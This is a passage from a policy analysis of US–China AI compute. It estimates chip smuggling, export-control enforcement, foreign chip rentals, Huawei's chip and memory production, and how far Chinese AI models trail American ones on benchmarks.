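| Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 |
| Total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

Neither of the two large cases has been proven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore lowered the figures, assuming that about 80% of the reporting is accurate and that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling, but the rate could be as low as 10% or as high as 80%. The guess draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other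 illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also reveals their earlier shipments. This method gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

Epoch AI made a separate estimate from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Reporters in 2024 found between 70 and 100 distributors, some handling a few dozen chips a month and one with a single order for 2,000. Epoch AI assumed that between 38 and 150 sellers each handled about 200 to 12,000 chips that year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median result was 700,000 H100e. To combine the two estimates, Epoch AI drew random values for every uncertain quantity many times and averaged the results.

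Fewer than half of the 660,000 H100e therefore come from documented cases, and the rest are inferred to have been smuggled undetected. Epoch AI also found that China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100e through legal purchases and domestic production. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about 35% of China's total compute, or 19% to 57% across the range of the smuggling estimate. These figures exclude chips rented abroad.

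Earlier estimates were lower but overlap with this one. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) calculated that these made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled the resale market largely on CNAS's method, so the agreement among the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks. The estimates can also change a lot with new information. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Super Micro indictment became public.

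### What customs records reveal

China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion going to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smuggling could explain the gap, because someone smuggling AI servers along this route has to hide the contents or the destination from the Malaysian authorities but may have no reason to lie to the Chinese ones.

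Trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, as Nanos and colleagues explain in SemiAnalysis. China records the country where goods were made, while Taiwan records the country it ships them to. If a server is made in Taiwan and sold to China through Malaysia, China records an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan records an export to Malaysia. Partly as a result, the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. The same difference in methods could widen the gap between Chinese and Malaysian records if servers assembled in Malaysia reach China through Singapore or Hong Kong. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China.

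Nanos and colleagues tell the two kinds of server apart by price. In 2026 the Indonesian and Malaysian servers in the data averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for an ordinary machine. They conclude that many contained AI chips and count at least $11 billion worth in the year's public trade statistics. Price can't show whether a sale was illegal, however. Washington has allowed some H200 sales since December 2025, and Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 of those chips had entered mainland China by November. At about $31,000 a chip, the price in the Super Micro case, they would account for a little over $1 billion.

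SemiAnalysis makes a much larger claim. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting those that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. SemiAnalysis tracks chips from the factory and compares shipments with the data centres it can find outside China. It could therefore mistake chips in warehouses, or in data centres it has missed, for chips that went to China. The firm sells the full data to subscribers, so most outsiders can't check the figure.

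### Converting gigawatts into chips

SemiAnalysis gives its figure in gigawatts of power, so comparing it with Epoch AI's requires an assumption about how much power each chip accounts for. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts 1.5 gigawatts into as many as 1.5 million chips, or one kilowatt each, which is roughly the power of a Blackwell chip alone. If SemiAnalysis means the power of a whole data centre, its figure also includes servers, networking and cooling, which could bring the total to about two kilowatts per chip.

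The Super Micro case gives a figure in between, at least 1.25 kilowatts per chip. Grunewald writes that the $2.5 billion of servers would have needed over 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips in them. The table converts chips to H100e at about 1.4 H100e per chip, the average in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate.

| Assumed power per chip | Chips in 1.5 GW | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kW (chip alone) | 1.5 million | 2.1 million |
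| 1.25 kW (Super Micro case) | 1.2 million | 1.7 million |
| 2 kW (whole data centre) | 750,000 | 1.1 million |

Every row of the table is well above Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e, but Epoch AI stopped counting at the end of 2025 and Patel and colleagues were writing in November 2026. Counted in chips rather than H100e, Epoch AI's median is 466,000 through 2025, including 280,000 that arrived in 2025. If smuggling had continued at that pace, the total would have been about 700,000 chips by early November 2026. Those chips would draw 1.4 gigawatts at two kilowatts each, almost exactly what SemiAnalysis reports. At one kilowatt each, they would draw 0.7 gigawatts, about half of SemiAnalysis's figure.

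So the two estimates may describe the same amount of smuggling, and if they differ, it is probably by no more than a factor of two or three. The pace of smuggling in 2026 is unknown. Epoch AI thought the disruption of several large operations might have reduced it, while the trade data suggest it rose.

### The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro and two associates with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. Prosecutors allege that they used dummy servers and false documents to deceive auditors. The indictment traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, all from April and May 2025, but prosecutors also allege that most of the servers the intermediary ordered went there. Press reports identify the intermediary as OBON, a Bangkok company. Grunewald points out that Thailand has only a few hundred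 megawatts of data-centre capacity, so an order needing over 100 megawatts should have looked strange. According to Epoch AI, BIS put a hold on shipments to the intermediary long before the allegations became public.

The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between 2023 and November 2025, and it legally rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it has not published the count. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

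If Nvidia is right, the diversions on Epoch AI's list total about 171,000 H100e rather than 282,000. But other allegations suggest more smuggling. According to Grunewald, two people told the news site The Information that a former Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China through Chinese companies. That would be about half of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. It is unclear how many of these chips, if any, Megaspeed had bought.

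The dispute over enforcement is about what happened to the investigation. A joint statement of 16 November from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gives the official account. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case.

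According to press reports summarised by Rhodium Group, Commerce paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and delayed an Entity List designation for months despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) reports that the Justice Department requested the pause, which is common when prosecutors take over a case. The accounts are partly compatible, because a criminal investigation could have continued while Commerce did not use its own powers. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reports that Democrats in Congress are investigating whether Nvidia's contacts influenced the outcome.

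The government had relied on Nvidia to audit Megaspeed, so Huang's resignation over his ties to the same former executive matters for enforcement. Nvidia's board brought him back on 23 November, less than two weeks after he left. Hours later, Commerce posted its decision to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, and will normally refuse licences to supply them. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had occurred. One of the seven is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export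 Blacklist* (2026). Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed seventeen months before the listing, so the listing mainly affects other suppliers.

### The capacity to enforce the rules

According to CNAS, BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025, about $55 million of which went to enforcement. At the prices in the Super Micro case, $55 million would buy fewer than 2,000 chips. CNAS calculated that the smugglers in three reported cases probably made $140 million in profit. The White House asked Congress to raise BIS's budget to $313 million for fiscal 2026, an increase of 64%.

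Inspectors have to do much of their work in other countries, with those countries' permission. Checks inside China can take weeks or months to arrange, and Chinese security staff escort the inspectors, according to a congressional letter that the House committee quotes about chipmaking machines. Singapore has made its own arrests. Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025) reports that Malaysia has required exporters of American AI chips to obtain a permit and give 30 days' notice since July 2025. In October 2026 Malaysian officials seized $12.2 million worth of AI servers that the shipper had declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The seizure shows that Malaysia enforces its rule, but it amounts to less than 0.5% of the gap that Juniewicz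 found.

The Commerce and Justice departments say that 17 people have faced charges in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, and that monetary penalties across all export-control cases have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. In one of those cases, the design-software company Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million for illegal sales to a Chinese military university.

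The House committee thinks the penalties are still too low to deter smugglers. US law generally caps the civil fine at twice the value of the illegal sale. Suppose a broker buys servers for $100 million and resells them in China for 1.5 to 2 times the price, the markup Epoch AI reports, gaining $50 million to $100 million. If BIS detects one scheme in four and always imposes the maximum fine of $200 million, the expected fine is $50 million, so the broker at worst breaks even on average. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for people American or allied police can arrest.

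Some sellers don't seem afraid of being caught. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified several Chinese companies that openly offer to sell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through Hong Kong, and at least one company claims to get them from Malaysia. These offers don't prove that the companies have the chips.

### Renting abroad, before and after November 2026

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a million H100e abroad, which is the largest number in its table and one of the least certain. It estimated a range for each known project, mostly in Southeast Asia, added these up, and multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. It asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would say. A companion article estimated China's total from the compute that Chinese models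 would need for training and use, and the result was almost the same as the table's total of 2.8 million H100e. This supports the total more than it supports the split between rented, smuggled and domestic chips.

Some individual projects are very large. The House committee cites reports that ByteDance was using about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud. A B200 has about 2.5 times the processing power of an H100, so this is roughly 90,000 H100 equivalents, more than a hundred times the amount that now triggers a licence requirement.

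Chinese companies seem able to use chips abroad for large training runs. The House committee cites reports that Alibaba trains its Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres. ChinaTalk doubts that companies can do this, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems mistaken, because the chips need fast connections only to one another, and the engineers directing them can be thousands of miles away.

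The November rule has first affected new supply, because operators of existing rentals have until February 2027 to get a licence. Besides the halted shipments and frozen loans, Nanos and colleagues report that Dell and Super Micro have told customers in Southeast Asia that they can't deliver servers already on order. No public evidence yet shows how much computing power Chinese companies have lost.

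Rhodium Group estimates that if Washington closed off remote access and smuggling and stopped licensing H200s, the compute installed in the United States in 2027 would be twelve times what Chinese companies could use, instead of six times. Chinese companies would then have about half as much compute as they otherwise would. This projection assumes a much tougher policy than the November rule alone, which doesn't restrict rentals inside the United States. Nobody can recall the chips that smugglers have already delivered.

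Tighter limits on renting could also increase smuggling. When the US restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, Chinese buyers lost a legal source of chips, and the Financial Times found that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China over the next three months. If data-centre operators in Southeast Asia now sell off their chips, Chinese companies that can no longer rent them will have a strong reason to buy them.

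## How fast China can make its own AI chips

The less computing power Chinese companies can rent or smuggle, the more they depend on Chinese factories. Huawei designs most of China's AI chips. Its processors increasingly come from SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, and it is starting to get memory from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT). SMIC can't buy the best chipmaking machines, and CXMT has only just begun to make the kind of memory AI chips need.

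### Printing fine features without EUV machines

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length in nanometres. The names no longer match any real measurement, but a lower number means more densely packed transistors. An immersion deep-ultraviolet machine can print the features of a 28-nanometre process in one exposure, according to ChinaTechNews in *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). To reach 7 nanometres with the same machine, a factory uses multipatterning, which splits the pattern for a single layer into several coarser patterns and prints them one after another, each slightly offset from the last.

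Every extra pass takes machine time, so the factory finishes fewer wafers a day. Each pass also has to line up almost perfectly with the earlier ones, and a small error can ruin the chip. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts SMIC's reported yield (the share of chips that work) below 50% for 7-nanometre chips, compared with 90% at TSMC. If both firms spent the same on each wafer, a working SMIC chip would cost at least 1.8 times as much. The SMIC yield figure is from July 2025 and may have improved since.

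Manufacturing defects ruin a larger share of AI chips than of phone chips, because defects occur at random across a wafer and a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain one. In a September 2026 study of Huawei, Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres worked, only 12% of AI processors measuring 800 square millimetres would. Huawei has responded by making the pieces smaller. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, joined two pieces of about 665 square millimetres, and the 2026 Ascend 950 joins two of about 400. At the same defect rate, that change would raise the share of working pieces from about 18% to 35%.

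However, smaller pieces hold fewer transistors, and SMIC already fits fewer into a given area than its rivals do. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before 2030.

### The shortage of memory

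High-bandwidth memory currently limits Huawei more than processors do. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. That was enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026.

CXMT has started making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation of high-bandwidth memory in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, cites a Reuters report from October that only 20% to 30% of these chips work, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. In late November no Chinese company was yet making high-bandwidth memory in volume, according to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*. Huawei was shipping memory under its own name without saying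 who made it.

Huawei has partly worked around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory by making two versions of the Ascend 950. The 950PR appears to use a cheaper kind of memory that CXMT can make in quantity. That memory moves 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 terabytes for the high-bandwidth memory in the 950DT. The 950PR is suited to reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less movement of data. Writing the answer requires the chip to read the model's weights over and over, so Huawei saves the scarce high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT.

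### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much less powerful. Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 at 4-bit arithmetic. At 8-bit arithmetic, the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027, which is close to McGuire's estimate.

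To project total output, Epoch AI estimated how much memory each company could get and how many chips that would be enough for. The 2026 figure includes foreign memory. For 2028, the study gives one case in which Huawei has only Chinese memory and another in which it also smuggles in ten times that amount.

| | 2026 | 2028, Chinese memory only | 2028, with heavy smuggling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output (H100e) | 880,000 | about 1 million | about 11 million |
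| Nvidia's output (H100e) | 23 million | nearly 100 million | nearly 100 million |
| Huawei as a share of Nvidia | under 4% | about 1% | about 11% |

Epoch AI calls the smuggling case implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. The case still shows that Huawei would remain far behind even with an enormous supply of foreign memory.

Huawei's share falls in the middle column even though CXMT expands a great deal. If Huawei had used only Chinese memory in 2026, Nvidia would have had 73 times as much usable memory and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, a gap of nearly 200 times in total computing power. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte to grow to 9 times, so the total gap would still be about 100 times. More memory will therefore help Huawei less and less unless its processors also improve.

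The 1% figure probably understates what Huawei could make without foreign memory, because it leaves out chips that use the cheaper kind of memory. Huawei plans to ship 750,000 of those chips in 2026. If it shipped the same number in 2028, at the same speed per chip, they would add nearly 400,000 H100e and bring Huawei to about 1.4% of Nvidia's output. The projection may be too high in other respects, because it assumes that CXMT roughly triples the number of wafers it starts for high-bandwidth memory between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, and that neither SMIC's processor production nor final packaging becomes a bottleneck first.

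Epoch AI also made a rougher calculation for 2030. With optimistic assumptions about all Chinese memory makers, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents that year, or 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

### The Horinger data centre

Satellite images offer a partial check on these estimates. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. AI chips give off a lot of heat, so the researchers counted and measured the cooling units on each building to work out how much power the servers inside could use. Blurred fan blades and water vapour above the cooling towers indicated which buildings were running.

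Satellite images don't show the chips themselves, so Cottier and Bye inferred the types from what Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equal in computing power to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much computing power, and even the top of the range would be about 12% of Colossus 2.

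Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the cost of the Horinger site at $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100 equivalent (H100e). Epoch estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site cost about $50,000 per H100e. Horinger should grow to 141,000 H100e by early 2028, when a building for Ascend 950 chips opens.

Another site in Inner Mongolia is already larger. It probably uses Huawei chips, possibly for ByteDance. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the site has computing power equivalent to 123,000 H100 chips and will reach 388,000 in the third quarter of 2027. Even then, it would have only about a third of Colossus 2's current computing power.

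### Reasons to expect faster progress

Huawei has customers for far more chips than it can make. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by TechNode (2026). That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so the installation schedule depends on Huawei's output. DeepSeek intends to use the chips to answer users' queries and has no plans to train models on them.

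Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's on memory bandwidth than on computing power. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two chips have the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Using only Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2028 would be 3.2% of Nvidia's measured by total memory bandwidth, compared with 1% measured by computing power. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that Huawei presented a faster schedule for its future chips in September. It had previously planned the Ascend 960 for late 2027 and the 970 for late 2028.

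Another approach is to connect many weak chips into one large system. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, while a standard Nvidia rack joins 72 chips. At 0.76 H100e per chip, the Huawei system has the computing power of about 290 H100s, compared with about 180 for an Nvidia rack of B200s. Huawei gets about 1.6 times the computing power from more than five times as many chips. Its next system, due at the end of 2026, will connect up to 8,192 chips. Huawei can't give every pair of chips in it a full-speed link, so performance will depend on how well software keeps related work on neighbouring chips.

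Connecting chips makes each one more useful but doesn't increase the supply. TechRadar's *Huawei throws massive 1-million NPU gauntlet at Nvidia and AMD* describes Huawei's plans for one cluster of more than 520,000 chips and another of more than a million. The smaller one would take about a third of Huawei's 2026 output. Large systems could matter most for training, where Huawei's software has been a serious weakness. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they never completed a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a more recent claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips.

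Chinese toolmakers have also surprised some forecasters. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would not make immersion deep-ultraviolet machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. A month later The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing them and was due to deliver the first ones to SMIC, CXMT and another chipmaker in 2026. ASML's shares fell more than 7%. But *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts the target at five machines a year, compared with about 130 from ASML, so the forecast about commercial scale could still be right.

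Chinese EUV machines are further off. A prototype existed in August but had not made any chips. In October a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, describes it as three to five years from mass production. ASML's machines use sources of 250 watts or more, and a weaker source means a longer exposure for every wafer. A working light source would not be enough, because a complete machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and positioning systems.

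Huawei's long-term answer is LogicFolding, a technique that bonds one layer of processor circuits on top of another to fit in more transistors without finer printing. Huawei is starting with phone chips in 2026 and plans to use the technique in AI chips from 2030. Most of the bonding machines it needs are not under export controls. But a stack works only if both layers do, which is less likely with larger chips. In Epoch AI's example, about half of the stacks made from two phone chips would work, compared with about 1% of stacks made from two 800-square-millimetre processors. Nvidia is expected to stack processors too, in 2028, using a much denser process.

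### Whether the controls caused the push for self-reliance

China was trying to make its own chips before the export controls, though Jensen Huang's case for selling chips to China rests partly on the idea that the controls push it to do so. China's 2014 investment fund started with $26.1 billion, according to Contrary Research. Blablová and Rahman note that the government's 2017 AI plan named hardware as a weakness.

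State funding did increase afterwards. A second round of the fund raised about $29 billion in 2019, and a third raised about $47.5 billion in May 2024. The increase after October 2022 was larger than the previous one, which fits Huang's argument. But ChatGPT came out less than two months after the controls, and China might have spent more on chips anyway to try to lead in AI. The 2019 round also came a few months after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, so it doesn't show what China would have done without American pressure. The three totals also exclude local subsidies, tax breaks and companies' own investment.

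According to the market analysts Yole Group, quoted in RealClearWire (2025), China has been "accelerating the development of an independent ecosystem" since the restrictions began. Yole expects China's share of the world's contract chipmaking capacity to rise from 21% to 30% by 2030. That share covers all kinds of chips, including older types that American controls mostly don't restrict, so it is a poor guide to how many AI chips China can make.

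The controls have had a clearer effect on customers. Blablová and Rahman counted 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, and over 90% were trained on Western hardware. Nvidia had about 90% of the Chinese market before the controls, and Huang said in May 2025 that its share had dropped to 50%. Chinese chipmakers now have the protected market Huang warned of, and Beijing has added to it by telling companies to buy Chinese chips.

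The controls on machines and memory have had the opposite effect, limiting how many chips Huawei can make for its customers. Huawei's recent output makes China look more self-reliant than it is. SemiAnalysis found that TSMC had made the vast majority of the processors in the Ascend 910B and 910C, which Huawei got through a front company in breach of US rules.

Without any controls, Huawei would probably have stayed with TSMC. It would have had more and better chips, while SMIC would have gone without its most demanding customer. The controls may therefore have made China's chip industry more independent and its supply of AI chips smaller. Nobody can measure either effect precisely, because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed if China had kept its access to American technology.

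### Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group projects a twelvefold gap between American and Chinese compute in 2027, assuming a strict American policy with no remote access, smuggling or H200 sales. It also considers a looser policy, in which President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. For each policy, it considers both slow and fast growth in Chinese chip production.

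| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In 2027 policy matters most, because Chinese factories still make so few chips that foreign ones are a large part of the total. By 2030 domestic production could matter about as much. If American compute that year is 100 units, Chinese companies under the stricter policy would have about 6 units with weak production and 20 with strong production. The looser policy would add roughly 14 units in either case.

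Strong production under the stricter policy would thus give China as much as weak production under the looser one. Once Washington has cut off foreign chips, further changes in the gap depend mainly on what Chinese factories produce, which is why Rhodium Group calls domestic production the dominant variable towards the end of its stricter scenario. Across all four cases, though, policy and production make about the same difference in 2030.

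American controls on chipmaking machines and memory also affect how many chips China can make. If those controls hold, the weak case becomes more likely. Epoch AI's 2030 calculation suggests that the strong case would require Chinese memory makers to do very well, since even under optimistic assumptions, Huawei's yearly output would be less than a fifth of Nvidia's 2028 level. The two estimates are only loosely comparable, because Rhodium Group counts all the chips in use, while Epoch AI counts one company's production in a single year.

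## Whether a shortage of chips holds back Chinese models

Supporters of chip controls expect developers with less compute to take longer to produce comparable models. Since 2023, Chinese models have reached each level of ability about seven months after American ones, on average. It is hard to say how much of that delay comes from a lack of chips, because Chinese developers also have less money, and some of them catch up by learning from American models.

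### National shares of compute

According to Epoch AI, the United States has received 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and China about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. The gap seems to be growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports from the same data that the American share was 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, so the average chip there is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

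These shares count chips by location, so a chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia counts as Malaysian. By ChinaTalk's estimates, the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad provide compute equal to a little over half of the compute inside China. Counting them as Chinese would lower the ratio to about 4.6 to one.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A Chinese model's lag is the time since an American model first reached the same score. By this measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have lagged by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

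The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a similar lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. On nine tests covering hacking, software engineering, science, reasoning and mathematics, V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier (CAISI 2026). On the tests DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked level with American models released only two months before it. CAISI's result is more trustworthy because CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any scores, and two of them use questions that are not public.

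In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 persuaded many people that Chinese models had closed the gap with American ones. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building web pages. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

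Estimates of how far the Chinese model Kimi K3 trails the US frontier depend on the index used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index, using preliminary scores. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the first index, and K3 is strong at both. Epoch AI's index also accounts for each test's difficulty, so it is the better guide to general ability. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) put the lag at four months or more, with six as his best guess.

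K3 was weaker at hacking. In UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American testing bodies, K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 flaws in browser software, K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. The assessment covers only hacking and does not estimate an overall lag. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai is six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

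Both countries have since released better models. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro matched one closed American model within 93 days, but trails the best ones by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis's index. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 in November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. K3's preliminary score was 155.5. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so four months after its release, K3 trailed the new record by more than a year of progress at that rate.

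### How a 2.7% gap can equal several months

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%. The figure is based on a public leaderboard where Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in March 2026, about 40 more than ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 (Caixin Global, *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds*, 2026).

The leaderboard's scores work like chess ratings. People compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one, and a model gains points when it wins. A lead of 40 points means that people prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Expressing that lead as a percentage of 1,503 makes little sense, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If every model got an extra 1,000 points, the expected win rates would stay the same, but the lead would fall from 2.7% to 1.6%.

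How many months a gap in points represents depends on how fast the leaders improve. In February 2025 OpenAI's o1 had about 1,406 points, so the American score rose by 97 points in 13 months, or about 7.5 a month. At that pace 40 points is a little over five months. K3 was also about five months behind on Epoch AI's index, although its score of 155.5 was less than 3% below the 160 of Claude Fable 5, the best public American model when K3 came out.

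A percentage can also be small because a test is too easy. CAISI's results for V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics contest) | 96% | 96% | 0 points |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% | 6 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 46% | 33 points |
| PortBench (software engineering) | 78% | 44% | 34 points |
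| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 32% | 39 points |

CAISI deals with this by estimating an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. A model's chance of solving a task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so it depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. By this method, GPT-5.5 has about 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. If V4 Pro solves half the tasks in a test, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93%, a difference of 43 points. On an easier test where V4 Pro solves 95%, GPT-5.5 should solve 99.6%, so the models look nearly equal.

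Reports that the gap between Chinese and US models is closing call for caution, because the difference in test scores shrinks as models approach full marks, even if the lag in months stays the same. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the difference fell from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring progress over several years with one set of tests, because each test suits the models of its own time.

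### Turning a chip shortage into a delay

Total AI computing power is growing so fast that even a country with a small share soon has as much as the leader had a year or so earlier. This comparison is best made in effective compute, the number of operations adjusted for how well a developer's methods use them. Suppose effective compute grows twelvefold a year, because developers use four times as many operations and better methods make each one three times as effective.

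If the leader's compute grows twelvefold a year, a country with a tenth as much is log 10 / log 12 = 0.93 years behind in compute, or about 11 months. Doubling the shortage, from tenfold to twentyfold, adds log 2 / log 12 = 0.28 years, or just over three months.

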